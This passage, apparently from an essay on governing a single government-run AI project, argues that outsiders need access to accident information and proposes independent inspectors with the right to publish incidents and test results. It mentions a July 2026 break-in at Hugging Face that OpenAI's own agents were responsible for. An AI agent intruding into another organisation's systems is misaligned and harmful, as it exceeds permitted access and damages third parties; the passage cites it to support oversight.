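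Outsiders would need information too, especially about accidents. A single project would have no competitor to embarrass it and could classify its failures as national secrets. Hugging Face revealed the break-in of July 2026 before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had belonged to a government project, the government might have been able to order Hugging Face to keep quiet. The project's founders could reduce this danger by giving independent inspectors access to the models and the right to publish incidents and test results, while still keeping training methods secret.
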